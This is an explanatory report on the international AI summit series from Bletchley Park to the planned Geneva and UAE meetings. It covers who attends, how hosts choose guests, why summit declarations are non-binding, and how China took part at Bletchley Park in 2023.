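# International AI summits: who attends, for how long, who sets the agenda, and whether they change policy

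## What the AI summits are

The AI summits are a series of meetings between governments on artificial intelligence. The first took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, and others followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates plans to host the sixth in 2028. Ministers and often heads of government attend, along with AI companies, researchers, international organisations and civil society groups.

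The AI summit series has no underlying treaty, membership list, permanent secretariat or rule for choosing the next host, so each host decides whom to invite and what to discuss. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) describes it as an "improvised sequence of summits". Thirty people from universities, think tanks and the AI company Google DeepMind wrote the memo, drawing on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits. They know well how the summits are run, but they also plainly want the series to survive.

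### From one meeting to a series

In the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, governments in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China stepped up their work on the risks of generative AI. *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation on AI safety*, a 2024 analysis from the Washington think tank Brookings, discusses the first summit in that context. Britain and the United States led the effort, and China was among the governments that attended.

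The UK government's *About the AI Safety Summit 2023* lists five objectives for the meeting. Participants were to reach a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, agree on a "forward process" for working together internationally, consider what individual organisations should do to make their systems safer, find areas for joint safety research, and show how safe development would let people use AI for good around the world. The forward process became the series of summits.

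*Frontier AI* means general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time, so the systems it covers change as the technology improves. Brookings gave GPT-4, Claude and Llama as examples in 2024, but that year's versions are now far behind the best. Velasco and colleagues prefer "advanced AI", which means nearly the same thing but also includes specialised systems, such as a very capable model built only for biology.

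The summits have no secretariat to carry work forward, so participants at the early summits set deadlines for the next one. In Seoul, companies promised to write frameworks for managing the risks of their models and to present them in Paris. Hosts have also worked together. Britain helped South Korea organise the Seoul summit, India co-chaired the Paris summit a year before holding its own, and Swiss officials worked closely with India while preparing their offer to host, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). The arrangement resembles what diplomats call a troika, in which the previous, current and next hosts work together, but no written rule requires it.

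Just before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues wrote that the summits had a regular rhythm. That was fair at the time, but the gaps have since grown. Seoul came about six months after Bletchley Park, Paris nine months after Seoul, and New Delhi a year after Paris. Geneva will come sixteen months after New Delhi.

The first summits also made AI safety institutes prominent. These new government bodies test advanced AI models and research their risks. Brookings counted seven countries that had set one up by 2024: Britain, the United States, South Korea, Canada, Japan, Singapore and France. The institutes' staff can report that a model is dangerous, but they are not regulators, and their finding does not by itself stop a company from releasing the model. Some governments have since renamed their institutes, and Britain's is now the AI Security Institute.

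### The summits in order

The attendance figures in the table measure different things. The Bletchley Park figure counts governments. The Paris figure, from the summit's closing statement, is the number of countries participants came from (over 100), and those participants included companies, academics and charities as well as ministers. For Seoul, Brookings describes the range of countries as similar to Bletchley Park's. A dash marks anything still to come or not firmly established.

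| Summit | Dates | Host | Governments present | Level of representation | Main document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park (AI Safety Summit) | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders and ministers | Bletchley Declaration |
| Seoul (AI Seoul Summit) | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Similar range to Bletchley Park | Mostly ministers | Seoul Declaration |
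| Paris (AI Action Summit) | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Participants from over 100 countries | Leaders and ministers | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet |
| New Delhi (AI Impact Summit) | 16–20 February 2026 | India | – | Leaders and ministers | New Delhi declaration |
| Geneva (Geneva AI Summit) | 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland, with the United Arab Emirates as partner | – | Mainly ministers responsible for AI | – |
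| United Arab Emirates | 2028 | United Arab Emirates | – | – | – |

The summits' names have changed as their subject has widened. The Bletchley Park summit dealt mainly with the safety of frontier AI. The Seoul summit added innovation and inclusion, and the French organisers added further topics such as work and culture.

### How a summit works

Most of the diplomacy happens before the summit starts. A head of state or government appoints a *sherpa*, a personal representative who prepares an international summit on the leader's behalf. Sherpas and their staff exchange drafts of the final text, find out which phrases a government cannot accept, and try to leave little for the leaders to argue over. Velasco and colleagues think a prominent host helps. When a prime minister or president has put personal prestige into an event, the negotiators can use its visibility to get commitments from other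 governments and companies.

The host government runs everything else, and the Swiss preparations show how long that takes. Albert Rösti, the minister whose department covers communications, said at the Paris summit in February 2025 that Switzerland would like to host one. The government made its plan public that June. In January 2026 it confirmed that the money was in place and left the final decision to the New Delhi summit the next month. Swissinfo reported in *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) that Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president, made the announcement there at a working session of heads of state and ministers. A country becomes the next host by offering and getting the current host's agreement, and no committee exists to choose between rival candidates.

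The Swiss Federal Council, the country's seven-member executive, then gave Rösti's department the lead and appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its Delegate for the summit (*Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). Gianotti directed the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025. She coordinates the preparations, recruits high-level participants and is supposed to encourage initiatives that the summit could launch. The government estimates that the main event will cost around 6 million Swiss francs. It will accept sponsors only if their money does not influence the official agenda or the political outcomes.

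Hosts also consult outsiders. French officials ran open working groups in the months before the Paris summit. The Swiss have a programme of preliminary events called "Road to Geneva", which the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes as open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. One was a roundtable in Bengaluru on 1 December 2026, where Indian and Swiss officials and researchers discussed access to computing power and secure data sharing, according to Business News This Week's *India and Switzerland Explore Partnership to Build*. An earlier consultation, summarised in ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026), produced a call for practical tools that would remain useful after the summit. Participants in these events give the host ideas but do not negotiate agreements.

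A summit consists of several meetings. The *leaders' session* brings together heads of state or government, or their deputies, and usually has fewer guests than the summit as a whole. The *ministers' session* is for the ministers responsible for technology and usually includes every government the host has invited. Panels, company announcements and exhibitions run alongside these sessions, which is why the New Delhi summit lasted five days. Parmelin spoke at its leaders' plenary on the fourth day.

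The summits produce three kinds of document. A *declaration* is a text that governments endorse by name. A *chair's statement* is the host's own record of what a session concluded, which is useful when participants broadly agree but would not all sign the same wording. Britain issued one at Bletchley Park on testing new models. *Voluntary pledges* usually come from companies. The best known are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which sixteen companies at the Seoul summit promised to publish safety frameworks, define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and hold back any model that exceeded it.

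A single summit can produce several documents with different signatories. Seoul produced a leaders' declaration, a ministerial statement, a statement of intent on safety science and the company commitments. It is rarely enough to know that a government "signed at Seoul" without knowing which document it signed.

### Why the documents do not bind

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. Courts look at a document's wording and circumstances, rather than its title, to work out whether the governments meant to take on legal obligations. Even a document with a modest title can be binding if its content is definite enough. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between foreign ministers were a binding agreement between Qatar and Bahrain, because they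 recorded undertakings that both had accepted.

The summit declarations are not legally binding, though a government that ignores one may embarrass itself. Governments use them to "affirm", "encourage" and "resolve". The texts have no clause on entry into force or procedure for settling disputes, and no parliament has to ratify them. A chair's statement carries even less weight because only the host has adopted it.

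Company pledges are not treaties either, because a treaty needs states on both sides. When a company publicly promises to publish a safety framework, it does not enter a contract with the governments at the summit, and they need their own legislation to fine it for breaking the promise. Legislators and regulators can borrow from a pledge when they write binding rules. Velasco and colleagues mention the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as one text that builds on what companies promised at the summits, though any legal force comes from EU law.

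### How the series differs from the G7, the OECD and the United Nations

The Group of Seven (G7), a club of large, rich democracies, is the body most like the AI summits. It too has no founding treaty and moves from host to host, but its membership is fixed and members know years in advance when they will host. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is based on a 1960 treaty and has a few dozen mostly wealthy member states and a permanent staff in Paris. Its council can make decisions that bind members, although the OECD's principles on AI are only a recommendation. The United Nations has a charter, and almost every state is a member. Its Security Council can impose obligations on all members, while the General Assembly, which has handled most of the UN's work on AI, can mostly only make recommendations. The AI summits have none of these powers or membership rules,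 so a host can invite China or a software company without anyone else's permission.

Velasco and colleagues argued that the series was worthwhile because it concentrated on the most capable AI systems, which no other forum did. That argument is weaker now that the summits have spread to other subjects and the UN holds a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, brought together several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The United Nations' *Featured Attendees (2026)* lists the presidents of Estonia, Rwanda and Bulgaria. If the aim is only to get many governments talking about AI, the UN can already do that with a larger membership and a permanent staff.

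### Plans for Geneva and the Emirates

As of early December 2026, the Geneva summit is still scheduled for 21 and 22 June 2027 at the Palexpo exhibition centre. NDTV reported in July 2026 that it will run back-to-back with AI for Good, an annual event of the UN's telecommunication agency. Rösti said then that Switzerland wanted to establish "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue, which suggests that at least one host sees the lack of structure as a problem.

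Swiss politicians are still arguing over what the summit should achieve. In October, members of all six groups in the National Council, the lower house of parliament, asked for verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent, Swissinfo reported in *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*. In November, the Federal Council opposed one motion calling for international rules on severe AI risks, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Cash's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an* reports that it is ready to accept other motions, which would instruct it to work towards common minimum standards for the most capable models. The National Council had not yet voted on those.

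The Emirates' role in the 2027 Geneva summit is unclear. WAM, the Emirati state news agency, announced in *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026) that the country would co-chair it. Parmelin called the country a "partner" in remarks quoted by Hindustan Times in *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva; UAE in 2028*. The Swiss government's August 2026 announcement on organising the summit does not mention the Emirates. The Emirates have committed to hosting the 2028 summit, but their announcement gave neither a city nor a date.

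Switzerland did not need anyone's agreement to change the format of the 2027 Geneva summit. It will mainly invite the ministers responsible for AI instead of heads of state and government, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*.

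## Who is invited, and what an invitation allows

Switzerland's decision to invite ministers instead of presidents settles the rank of the guests at Geneva, but hosts have other questions to settle about the guest list. News reports tend to blur these questions by saying that a country "attended" a summit. That can mean that the country was invited, had a delegate in a particular session, sent a leader and not just an official, negotiated the final text, signed it, or is named in the published record. A country that meets one of these descriptions usually meets most of the others, but every summit so far has had exceptions.

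### Six meanings of attendance

An invitation does not always get a delegate into the room. Perrigo's TIME report on the New Delhi summit, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (2026), describes long queues at the venue and delegates who could not get to their own panels.

Hosts also close some sessions to some of the attending governments. Velasco and colleagues list Brazil and Kenya among the governments at Bletchley Park on the first day, but neither had a seat at the leaders' session on the second.

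Delegations also vary in rank. More than twenty heads of state went to New Delhi, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, an analysis from the American think tank IAPS. China sent Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, led the American delegation. A year earlier in Paris, the United States had sent Vice President JD Vance. Yet the United States refused to sign the Paris statement and then endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported, so a lower-ranking delegation does not necessarily mean less interest. China's delegation may have been small because the summit fell during the Chinese New Year holiday. Velasco and colleagues think that uneven ranks cause tension between delegations. They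 would like the series to copy the G20 and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, which make clear that they expect heads of state to attend.

Velasco and colleagues call the next step "level of involvement", meaning how far a government can shape what a summit produces. At the lowest level, a government only observes. At a higher level it speaks in the discussions, and at the highest it negotiates and endorses the final documents. But a government can endorse a text without negotiating it. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined the New Delhi declaration in the three days after its release, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). By then they could only accept or decline the text, even if they had commented on earlier drafts.

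A country can also attend without signing. Britain started the series and took part in Paris, but it joined the United States in refusing to sign the statement, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The public record can mislead even about which countries came. The guest list for Bletchley Park, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), dates from the day before the summit and includes New Zealand but not Chile. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists Chile, and Velasco and colleagues do not name New Zealand among the participants. The totals are the same, so comparing them would not reveal the change. Neither document gives a reason, but the most likely one is a late change of plan.

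Velasco and colleagues count 28 participants, including the EU but not Britain, the host. Most reports give 28 countries, including Britain, plus the EU. Both totals come from the same 29 governments, if the EU counts as one.

### Four ways of choosing participants

The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) gave a loose rule for selecting guests. It said the summit would include a small number of countries, academics, civil society representatives and companies who had "already done thinking in this area". British officials decided who met that description, and a government they left out could not know what it should have done to qualify.

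Velasco and colleagues compare four models for drawing up the invitation list. They published their memo on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, so it does not assess that summit, although it was only posted to arXiv, a public server for research papers, in January 2026. They wrote it as a policy briefing for officials and say that it is not academic research. They also warn that a name on the author list does not imply agreement with every recommendation. They did not measure how well the four models perform. The advantages and drawbacks below are informed opinion, drawn partly from comparisons with bodies such as the G7 and the UN.

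| Model | Who gets in | Gains | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host decides | Whoever the host invites, perhaps after it has consulted the previous and next hosts | The host keeps control, fits the guests to the agenda and decides quickly | Guests change from one summit to the next, and the choice can look like favouritism |
| Fixed criteria | Countries that meet agreed tests, such as AI capability or having rules on AI | Continuity, focused talks, possibly stronger commitment, and a clear way for others to join | A few powerful countries may dominate, and fair criteria are hard to agree |
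| Core group plus guests | Permanent members and a number of countries the host picks | Continuity, with some room for new voices | Tension between members and guests |
| Open to all | Every country that wants to come, perhaps with places for each region | Wide legitimacy and the greatest range of views | Decisions are difficult, results may be weak and the agenda can sprawl |

Governments would have trouble writing fixed criteria, although these sound like the fairest of the four options. Velasco and colleagues suggest AI development and regulatory frameworks as possible tests, and add "FLOP" with a question mark. FLOP are the arithmetic operations a computer performs, and the number used in training is a common measure of a model's size. Each test would admit different countries. The United States and China would easily pass a test of computing power, which much of Europe might fail, whereas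 a test of regulation would suit the EU well. Each government would presumably argue for the test on which it scores best. If governments agreed on criteria, countries outside the group could at least see what joining required.

A core group with guests avoids some of that argument, because a country that fails to become a member can still attend. But it creates another argument about the role of guests, since a country that can speak but has no part in the decisions may doubt that it was worth sending a minister. Velasco and colleagues accept that risk and recommend a *two-track summit*, in which a core group handles frontier AI and a wider group discusses other subjects.

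### How Seoul, Paris and New Delhi chose their guests

Hosts have used their freedom to choose guests in very different ways. South Korea hardly used it. According to Velasco and colleagues, Seoul had the same 28 participants and format as Bletchley Park, with a day for all the ministers and a virtual meeting for the smaller group of leaders. The event was meant to be modest. Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, a law firm's note on the first summit, describes plans for a smaller virtual summit in South Korea, with the next full in-person one in France.

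South Korea had only six months to prepare, so keeping the old invitation list made sense. Keeping it also gave Seoul the continuity that Velasco and colleagues expect from fixed criteria, even though the series had no criteria. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the series as having "twin tracks", a larger one that includes China and a smaller one for American allies, and South Korea kept both.

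France's guest list was much longer. Velasco and colleagues expected more than 90 countries in Paris, over three times as many as at Bletchley Park, and *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) puts attendance at over 1,000 people. Attendance was still by invitation, so the summit belongs under the host-decides model despite its size. A host can evidently get much of the breadth of an open summit while still choosing who attends.

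New Delhi is the hardest of the three to classify. The organisers planned a five-day event, but the declaration came out on the sixth day. India opened the event to the public, which no earlier host had done. S. Krishnan, the senior official at the Indian technology ministry, called this a deliberate effort to democratise the summit, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026).

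Estimates of attendance at the India-AI Impact Summit differ by a factor of three. More than 200,000 people had registered online when it opened, according to *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 begins in New Delhi* (2026) by News On AIR, India's public broadcaster. Brookings gives 300,000, and Alanoca and Okolo cite 600,000 recorded participants. Some of these figures may count registrations, and others may count visits over several days. *The Biggest AI Summit Yet*, by Fathom, an American AI policy group that attended, counted 400 official sessions.

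Hardly any of these people took part in the diplomacy. The government expected more than 20 heads of state and government and around 60 ministers and vice ministers, according to PMIndia's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Summit 2026 on 19 February*. Prime Minister Narendra Modi had invited the leaders, according to a foreign ministry press release cited in New Kerala's *Global Leaders Unite at India-AI Summit 2026* (2026). The official agenda from IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, listed a research symposium and industry sessions on 18 February, then the opening ceremony, a roundtable for chief executives and the leaders' plenary on the 19th.

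Perrigo reported that the New Delhi venue was open to the public for the first couple of days. On the leaders' day, the organisers restricted entry at short notice, apparently for security, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic spoke to a hall that was more than half empty. Under the memo's open-to-all model, any country can join a summit. The New Delhi event included a very large trade fair and was open to any member of the public who registered, but Modi's government chose which leaders to invite, so for governments it was another host-decides summit.

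In a July 2026 follow-up to the memo, Velasco and colleagues again called for two tracks, so that wider public engagement would not take away from work on frontier AI.

### Companies, researchers and civil society

Governments were a minority of the guests at Bletchley Park. The published list has 27 governments besides Britain's, 7 international organisations, 40 industry bodies and 46 academic and civil society bodies. About 150 people attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), so most of the 120 bodies listed can have sent no more than one person.

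Twenty of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees*. UKTN classed 34 of the 40 as technology companies, and 18 of those as large, established firms. The remaining six included trade bodies such as techUK. An American majority among the frontier AI companies was unavoidable in 2023, but the list also included many other companies, such as Sony, Salesforce and Palantir.

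Each of these groups forms a separate *attendance tier*, a class of participant with its own rights to attend sessions, negotiate or sign. Governments and the EU sign the declarations, and companies sign their own pledges. Researchers sign neither, but at Bletchley Park Britain asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead an international report on the science of AI safety. Researchers also ran some of the discussion there, including Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who chaired the roundtable on what the international community should do about AI. Civil society groups could join the roundtables but had no document of their own.

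The list included critics of the industry such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, but no trade unions. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reported that unions and civil society groups called the summit a "missed opportunity". They objected that it excluded workers, was dominated by big technology companies and gave more attention to future dangers than to existing harms.

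Some attendees agreed with them. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, told Computer Weekly that she wanted unions, workers and "ordinary people" at future summits, as well as more voices from poorer countries. She had just heard companies describe their safety policies, and compared the companies to children marking their own homework. Her remarks are one of the few accounts of the roundtables, because the organisers kept the press out and the chairs reported back by livestream at the end of the day.

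In its defence, the British government said it had consulted more widely beforehand, at events hosted by the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK. Those events gave more people a chance to speak, but not to meet foreign ministers or company heads.

In their memo, Velasco and colleagues say that choosing non-state participants is somewhat easier than choosing countries, because only a handful of companies build advanced AI. That reasoning doesn't extend to unions, charities and universities, which number in the thousands and have no agreed ranking. They suggest that companies could have observer status if only countries can be members. They argue that leaving companies out altogether would give states a stronger role, but the talks would lose technical depth and the results might have less practical effect.

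France's open working groups partly addressed the complaints. Along with affiliated events, they let organisations contribute without a seat among the delegations. Velasco and colleagues recommend this arrangement as one way to bring outsiders in.

The New Delhi summit admitted far more people, and the complaints changed. Alanoca and Okolo welcome the end of the invitation-only format but argue that civil society groups were still missing from the main discussions, while the heads of large technology companies took part in them on the fourth day. They draw on Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, who also pointed out that the dates clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. She made these points on the summit's only all-women panel, held in a distant room in the last slot of the last day.

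Alanoca and Okolo write as advocates, and "exclusion" is too strong a word for the summit as a whole, since Nelson was on a panel. It fits the high-level sessions better. Ashley Casovan, who runs an AI governance centre at the IAPP, a professional association, had a similar experience. In *Notes from the AI Governance Center* she reports that her organisation presented two panels, but that she had hoped for a summit with civil society "at the table". The summit had 400 sessions to fill, so a panel was much easier to get than a place in the talks.

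Some groups have stopped waiting for an invitation. Alanoca and Okolo describe side events, among them AI Safety Connect and the Global South AI Research Colloquium, that have become regular meeting places for people left out of the main programme. They ask the Swiss hosts of the Geneva summit to pick dates that suit people from different regions, to involve civil society in designing the agenda, and to help with visas and the cost of staying in one of the world's most expensive cities. The non-profit Partnership on AI, in *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, promised regular calls to prepare advice for the hosts. It also said it would track whether participants keep the commitments they make at the summits, which an organisation can do without an invitation.

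### Hard cases

According to the programme, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the prime minister was due to spend the second day at Bletchley Park meeting a "small group" of governments, companies and experts while other ministers met in parallel. The outcome was a chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which names eleven governments, counting Britain and the EU, and ten companies. The day does not fit a ranking of tiers with governments at the top, companies below them and civil society further down.

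Eighteen of the governments behind the Bletchley Declaration are absent from that statement. The head of a start-up such as Inflection AI could therefore attend a session closed to India's minister. That session produced a plan for governments to test new models before release, while the parallel roundtables dealt with softer topics. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which contains the chairs' summaries of those roundtables, covers skills, public services, development and the danger of deepfakes in elections.

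The companies had better access than most ministers that day. India's minister, for example, had no seat in the testing session. But the minister could sign the declaration for a government, and the companies could not. Neither outranks the other in every respect, so a description of a tier has to list its rights one by one.

The chair's summary of the summit mentions civil society representatives at the same session, a meeting of leaders and AI developers, but the *Safety Testing* statement names only governments and companies. Someone who read only the statement would not know that anyone else had attended.

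Japan, South Korea and Singapore were due to join the second-day leaders by video, according to The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023). The statement lists all three beside the governments whose leaders had travelled. Joining by video probably still made a difference, because a remote leader misses the conversations in the corridor, where a good deal of bargaining happens. At Seoul the leaders' meeting was virtual, so no leader had the advantage of those conversations. A remote leader can still speak during the session and, most importantly, object before the host publishes a text.

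International organisations do not fit into one tier either. The Bletchley Park guest list puts the European Commission under "multilateral organisations", with the UN, the OECD and UNESCO, but the EU endorsed the declaration alongside the states and the UN did not. A footnote to the *Safety Testing* statement extends the words "governments" and "countries" to international organisations acting within their legislative or executive powers. That describes the EU, which can make law for its members. The South African broadcaster eNCA reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, joined the leaders on the second day, but the statement does not name the UN as a party.

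A company can also make commitments at a summit whose declaration its government does not sign. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) records that the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, while China did not sign the Seoul Declaration. Zhipu's commitments covered only its own models and did not bind the Chinese government.

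## Attending for one day: China at Bletchley Park

The Chinese government said that its delegate attended both days of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and a British organiser confirmed this to Parliament a few days later. China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day but did not appear in the group photograph on the second, so it looked as though Britain had offered it *day-limited participation*, an invitation that covers some days of a summit and not others. Britain apparently closed one important meeting to China, but not the whole second day.

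A day limit is a particularly crude restriction for a host to place on a guest, because it keeps the guest out of harmless sessions as well as sensitive ones on the days it can't attend. Observers can usually sit through an entire summit but cannot negotiate or sign anything. A closed session has its own guest list, and a government that isn't on it may still be meeting other delegations next door. When a delegation is low-ranking, that is normally the choice of the government that sends it, not the host.

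The one-day limit must also apply to a government, not just to one of its members. Lee Hsien Loong, then Singapore's prime minister, was due to join only on the second day, at Rishi Sunak's invitation, according to the Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong's Participation in the AI Safety Summit* (2023). But Singapore also backed the first day's declaration, so the one-day invitation applied only to Lee.

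### The row over the invitation

Sunak announced the summit in June 2023 without saying whether China would attend. Britain invited China after weeks of speculation, but the extent of its participation remained unclear, according to *China and the UK are Seeking to Shape the Global AI Discourse*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI. When it reported the invitation, The Independent noted that security rows, including one over the arrest of a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act, had strained relations between the two countries.

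On 16 September the Guardian reported that Sunak was considering admitting Chinese officials to the first day only. The next day the Chinese state newspaper Global Times responded with *UK continued hyping of 'China spies' farce exposed Sunak admin's weakness* (2023), in which Cui Hongjian, a professor at Beijing Foreign Studies University, called the idea a "discriminative restriction" and said China might refuse to come. Global Times is combative even by the standards of state media, and it had good reason to quote people who were annoyed. Still, a refusal was a real possibility, and it would have been more embarrassing for Sunak than for China.

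Sunak's critics at home wanted China not to be invited. The week before the summit, his predecessor Liz Truss published a letter asking him to withdraw the invitation. City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* reported that she was "deeply disturbed" by it. According to HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*, she mainly argued that China had used technology to oppress its own people and that nobody could reasonably expect it to keep to anything agreed at the summit. She wanted Britain to work with its allies instead. The public may have been less opposed than Truss, as Global Times cited a poll for the Mail on Sunday in which more people supported inviting China than opposed it.

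Sunak defended the invitation to China in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October. He said that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to involve all the leading AI powers, and that inviting China was the right thing to do even if it "might not have been the easy thing" (*UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*). A later section covers the general case for including rivals.

Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, confirmed that morning that China had accepted the UK's invitation, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023). By the afternoon, Sunak said he could not be completely certain that China would attend, according to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023).

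The United States had given China a reason to stay away by tightening its controls on exports of advanced AI chips on 17 October. A day later Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposed barriers and "unilateral coercive measures". Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023), published two days before the summit, judged that China was keeping open the option of withdrawing late. So Britain was trying to persuade China to attend while also planning for a summit without it.

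Dowden came close to announcing that plan on the first day of the summit. He told Bloomberg TV that like-minded countries would work together in some sessions and that "it might not be appropriate for China to join" them. He did not say which sessions.

### Two meetings at once

The UK Government had published its programme on 16 October, ten days before Sunak's speech. The first day opened with a plenary, followed by eight roundtables. Four covered risks: misuse of AI in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of human control, and damage to society through bias or election disruption. The other four were about what AI developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do. The day ended with a panel on education.

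Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening plenary, sharing the stage with Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary. He called for cooperation and a larger role for developing countries, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. He also defended the open release of AI models and said every country had the right to develop the technology. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall and Gordon, 2023) quotes Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a military affairs think tank, who took the remark about rights as a reference to the chip controls.

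Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, was to chair a meeting of ministers on the second day while Sunak met a small group. The programme did not say which governments were in Sunak's group. Matt Clifford, an investor who was one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, gave the best account of how the organisers divided the guests when he and Emran Mian, a senior official in Donelan's department, gave evidence to MPs on 8 November. The transcript is the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023).

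| | Prime minister's session | Ministers' session |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Rishi Sunak | Michelle Donelan |
| Governments | Eleven, counting Britain and the EU | Ministers from every country at the summit |
| Other participants | Ten companies and some civil society representatives | None, by Clifford's account |
| China | Not included | Wu Zhaohui attended |
| Main result | Plan for testing new AI models | Support for a scientific report |

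The UK Government's safety-testing statement lists eleven governments and authorities: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Clifford described them as the G7 plus Singapore, South Korea and Australia. The eleventh is the EU, which takes part in the G7 but is not one of its seven countries.

The ten companies are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Clifford counted nine, presumably because he treated Google and Google DeepMind as one. Seven of his nine had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The organisers added Mistral, a young French company, because it released its models openly and they wanted that point of view represented. They also added Elon Musk's company, which Clifford called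 X but which is listed in the statement as xAI. All the companies had a separate invitation for the second day.

### Where Wu Zhaohui was on the second day

Wu did not appear at any public event on 2 November. Britain described the countries in Sunak's session as "like-minded" and did not list China among them. Sunak did not answer directly when a journalist asked why he had excluded China from the final day. He said he had achieved what he wanted. Some people had told him not to invite China, he said, and others had told him he would never reach an agreement with it, and "both were wrong".

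The Chinese science ministry corrected the impression the next day, telling Reuters that Wu had been present on the Thursday (Reuters, *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*, 2023). When Reuters asked why he had missed the public events, the ministry referred the question to the British. A British spokesperson declined to discuss individual countries.

Clifford cleared up most of the confusion the following week. When Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP, asked, Clifford confirmed that the Chinese minister had been present on the Thursday but absent from the public events. China had taken part in Donelan's meeting and had never been due to join Sunak's. Clifford naturally wanted the summit to sound like a success, but his account agrees with the Chinese ministry's, and both fit the published documents. Britain and China also had no obvious motive to invent the same story, especially one that neither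 had chosen to publicise.

Some commentators have misreported which meetings Wu attended. The computer scientist Wendy Hall and Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, wrote that he had attended the closed-door "government leaders' meetings" on the second day (Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*).

Reuters made the same slip in its headline. "Leaders' meetings" was probably a loose name for everything that happened that day, since the official statement does not list China and Clifford specified who met where.

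Carnegie Endowment (2023) made a more serious mistake about what China signed, writing that Britain had persuaded China, Brazil, India and Indonesia to sign the commitment on testing. None of the four is on the official list. British wording may have encouraged the error. The technology department's written statement to MPs, UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), first credits the testing agreement to "an unprecedented range of attendees" and only later limits it to the countries and companies taking part.

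The Guardian's September report may also be consistent with what happened. Clifford told MPs that the organisers decided early on to make the first day broad and inclusive, "then realised" that there was too much material for one day and added a ministers' meeting on the second. If the Guardian's sources were describing the plan before that addition, China would have had nothing to attend on 2 November. Clifford also insisted that the plan had not changed and that the summit was always going to have a broad track and a narrow one. That is hard to reconcile with his account of adding a meeting, unless he meant only that the organisers had always intended to hold the narrow session without China.

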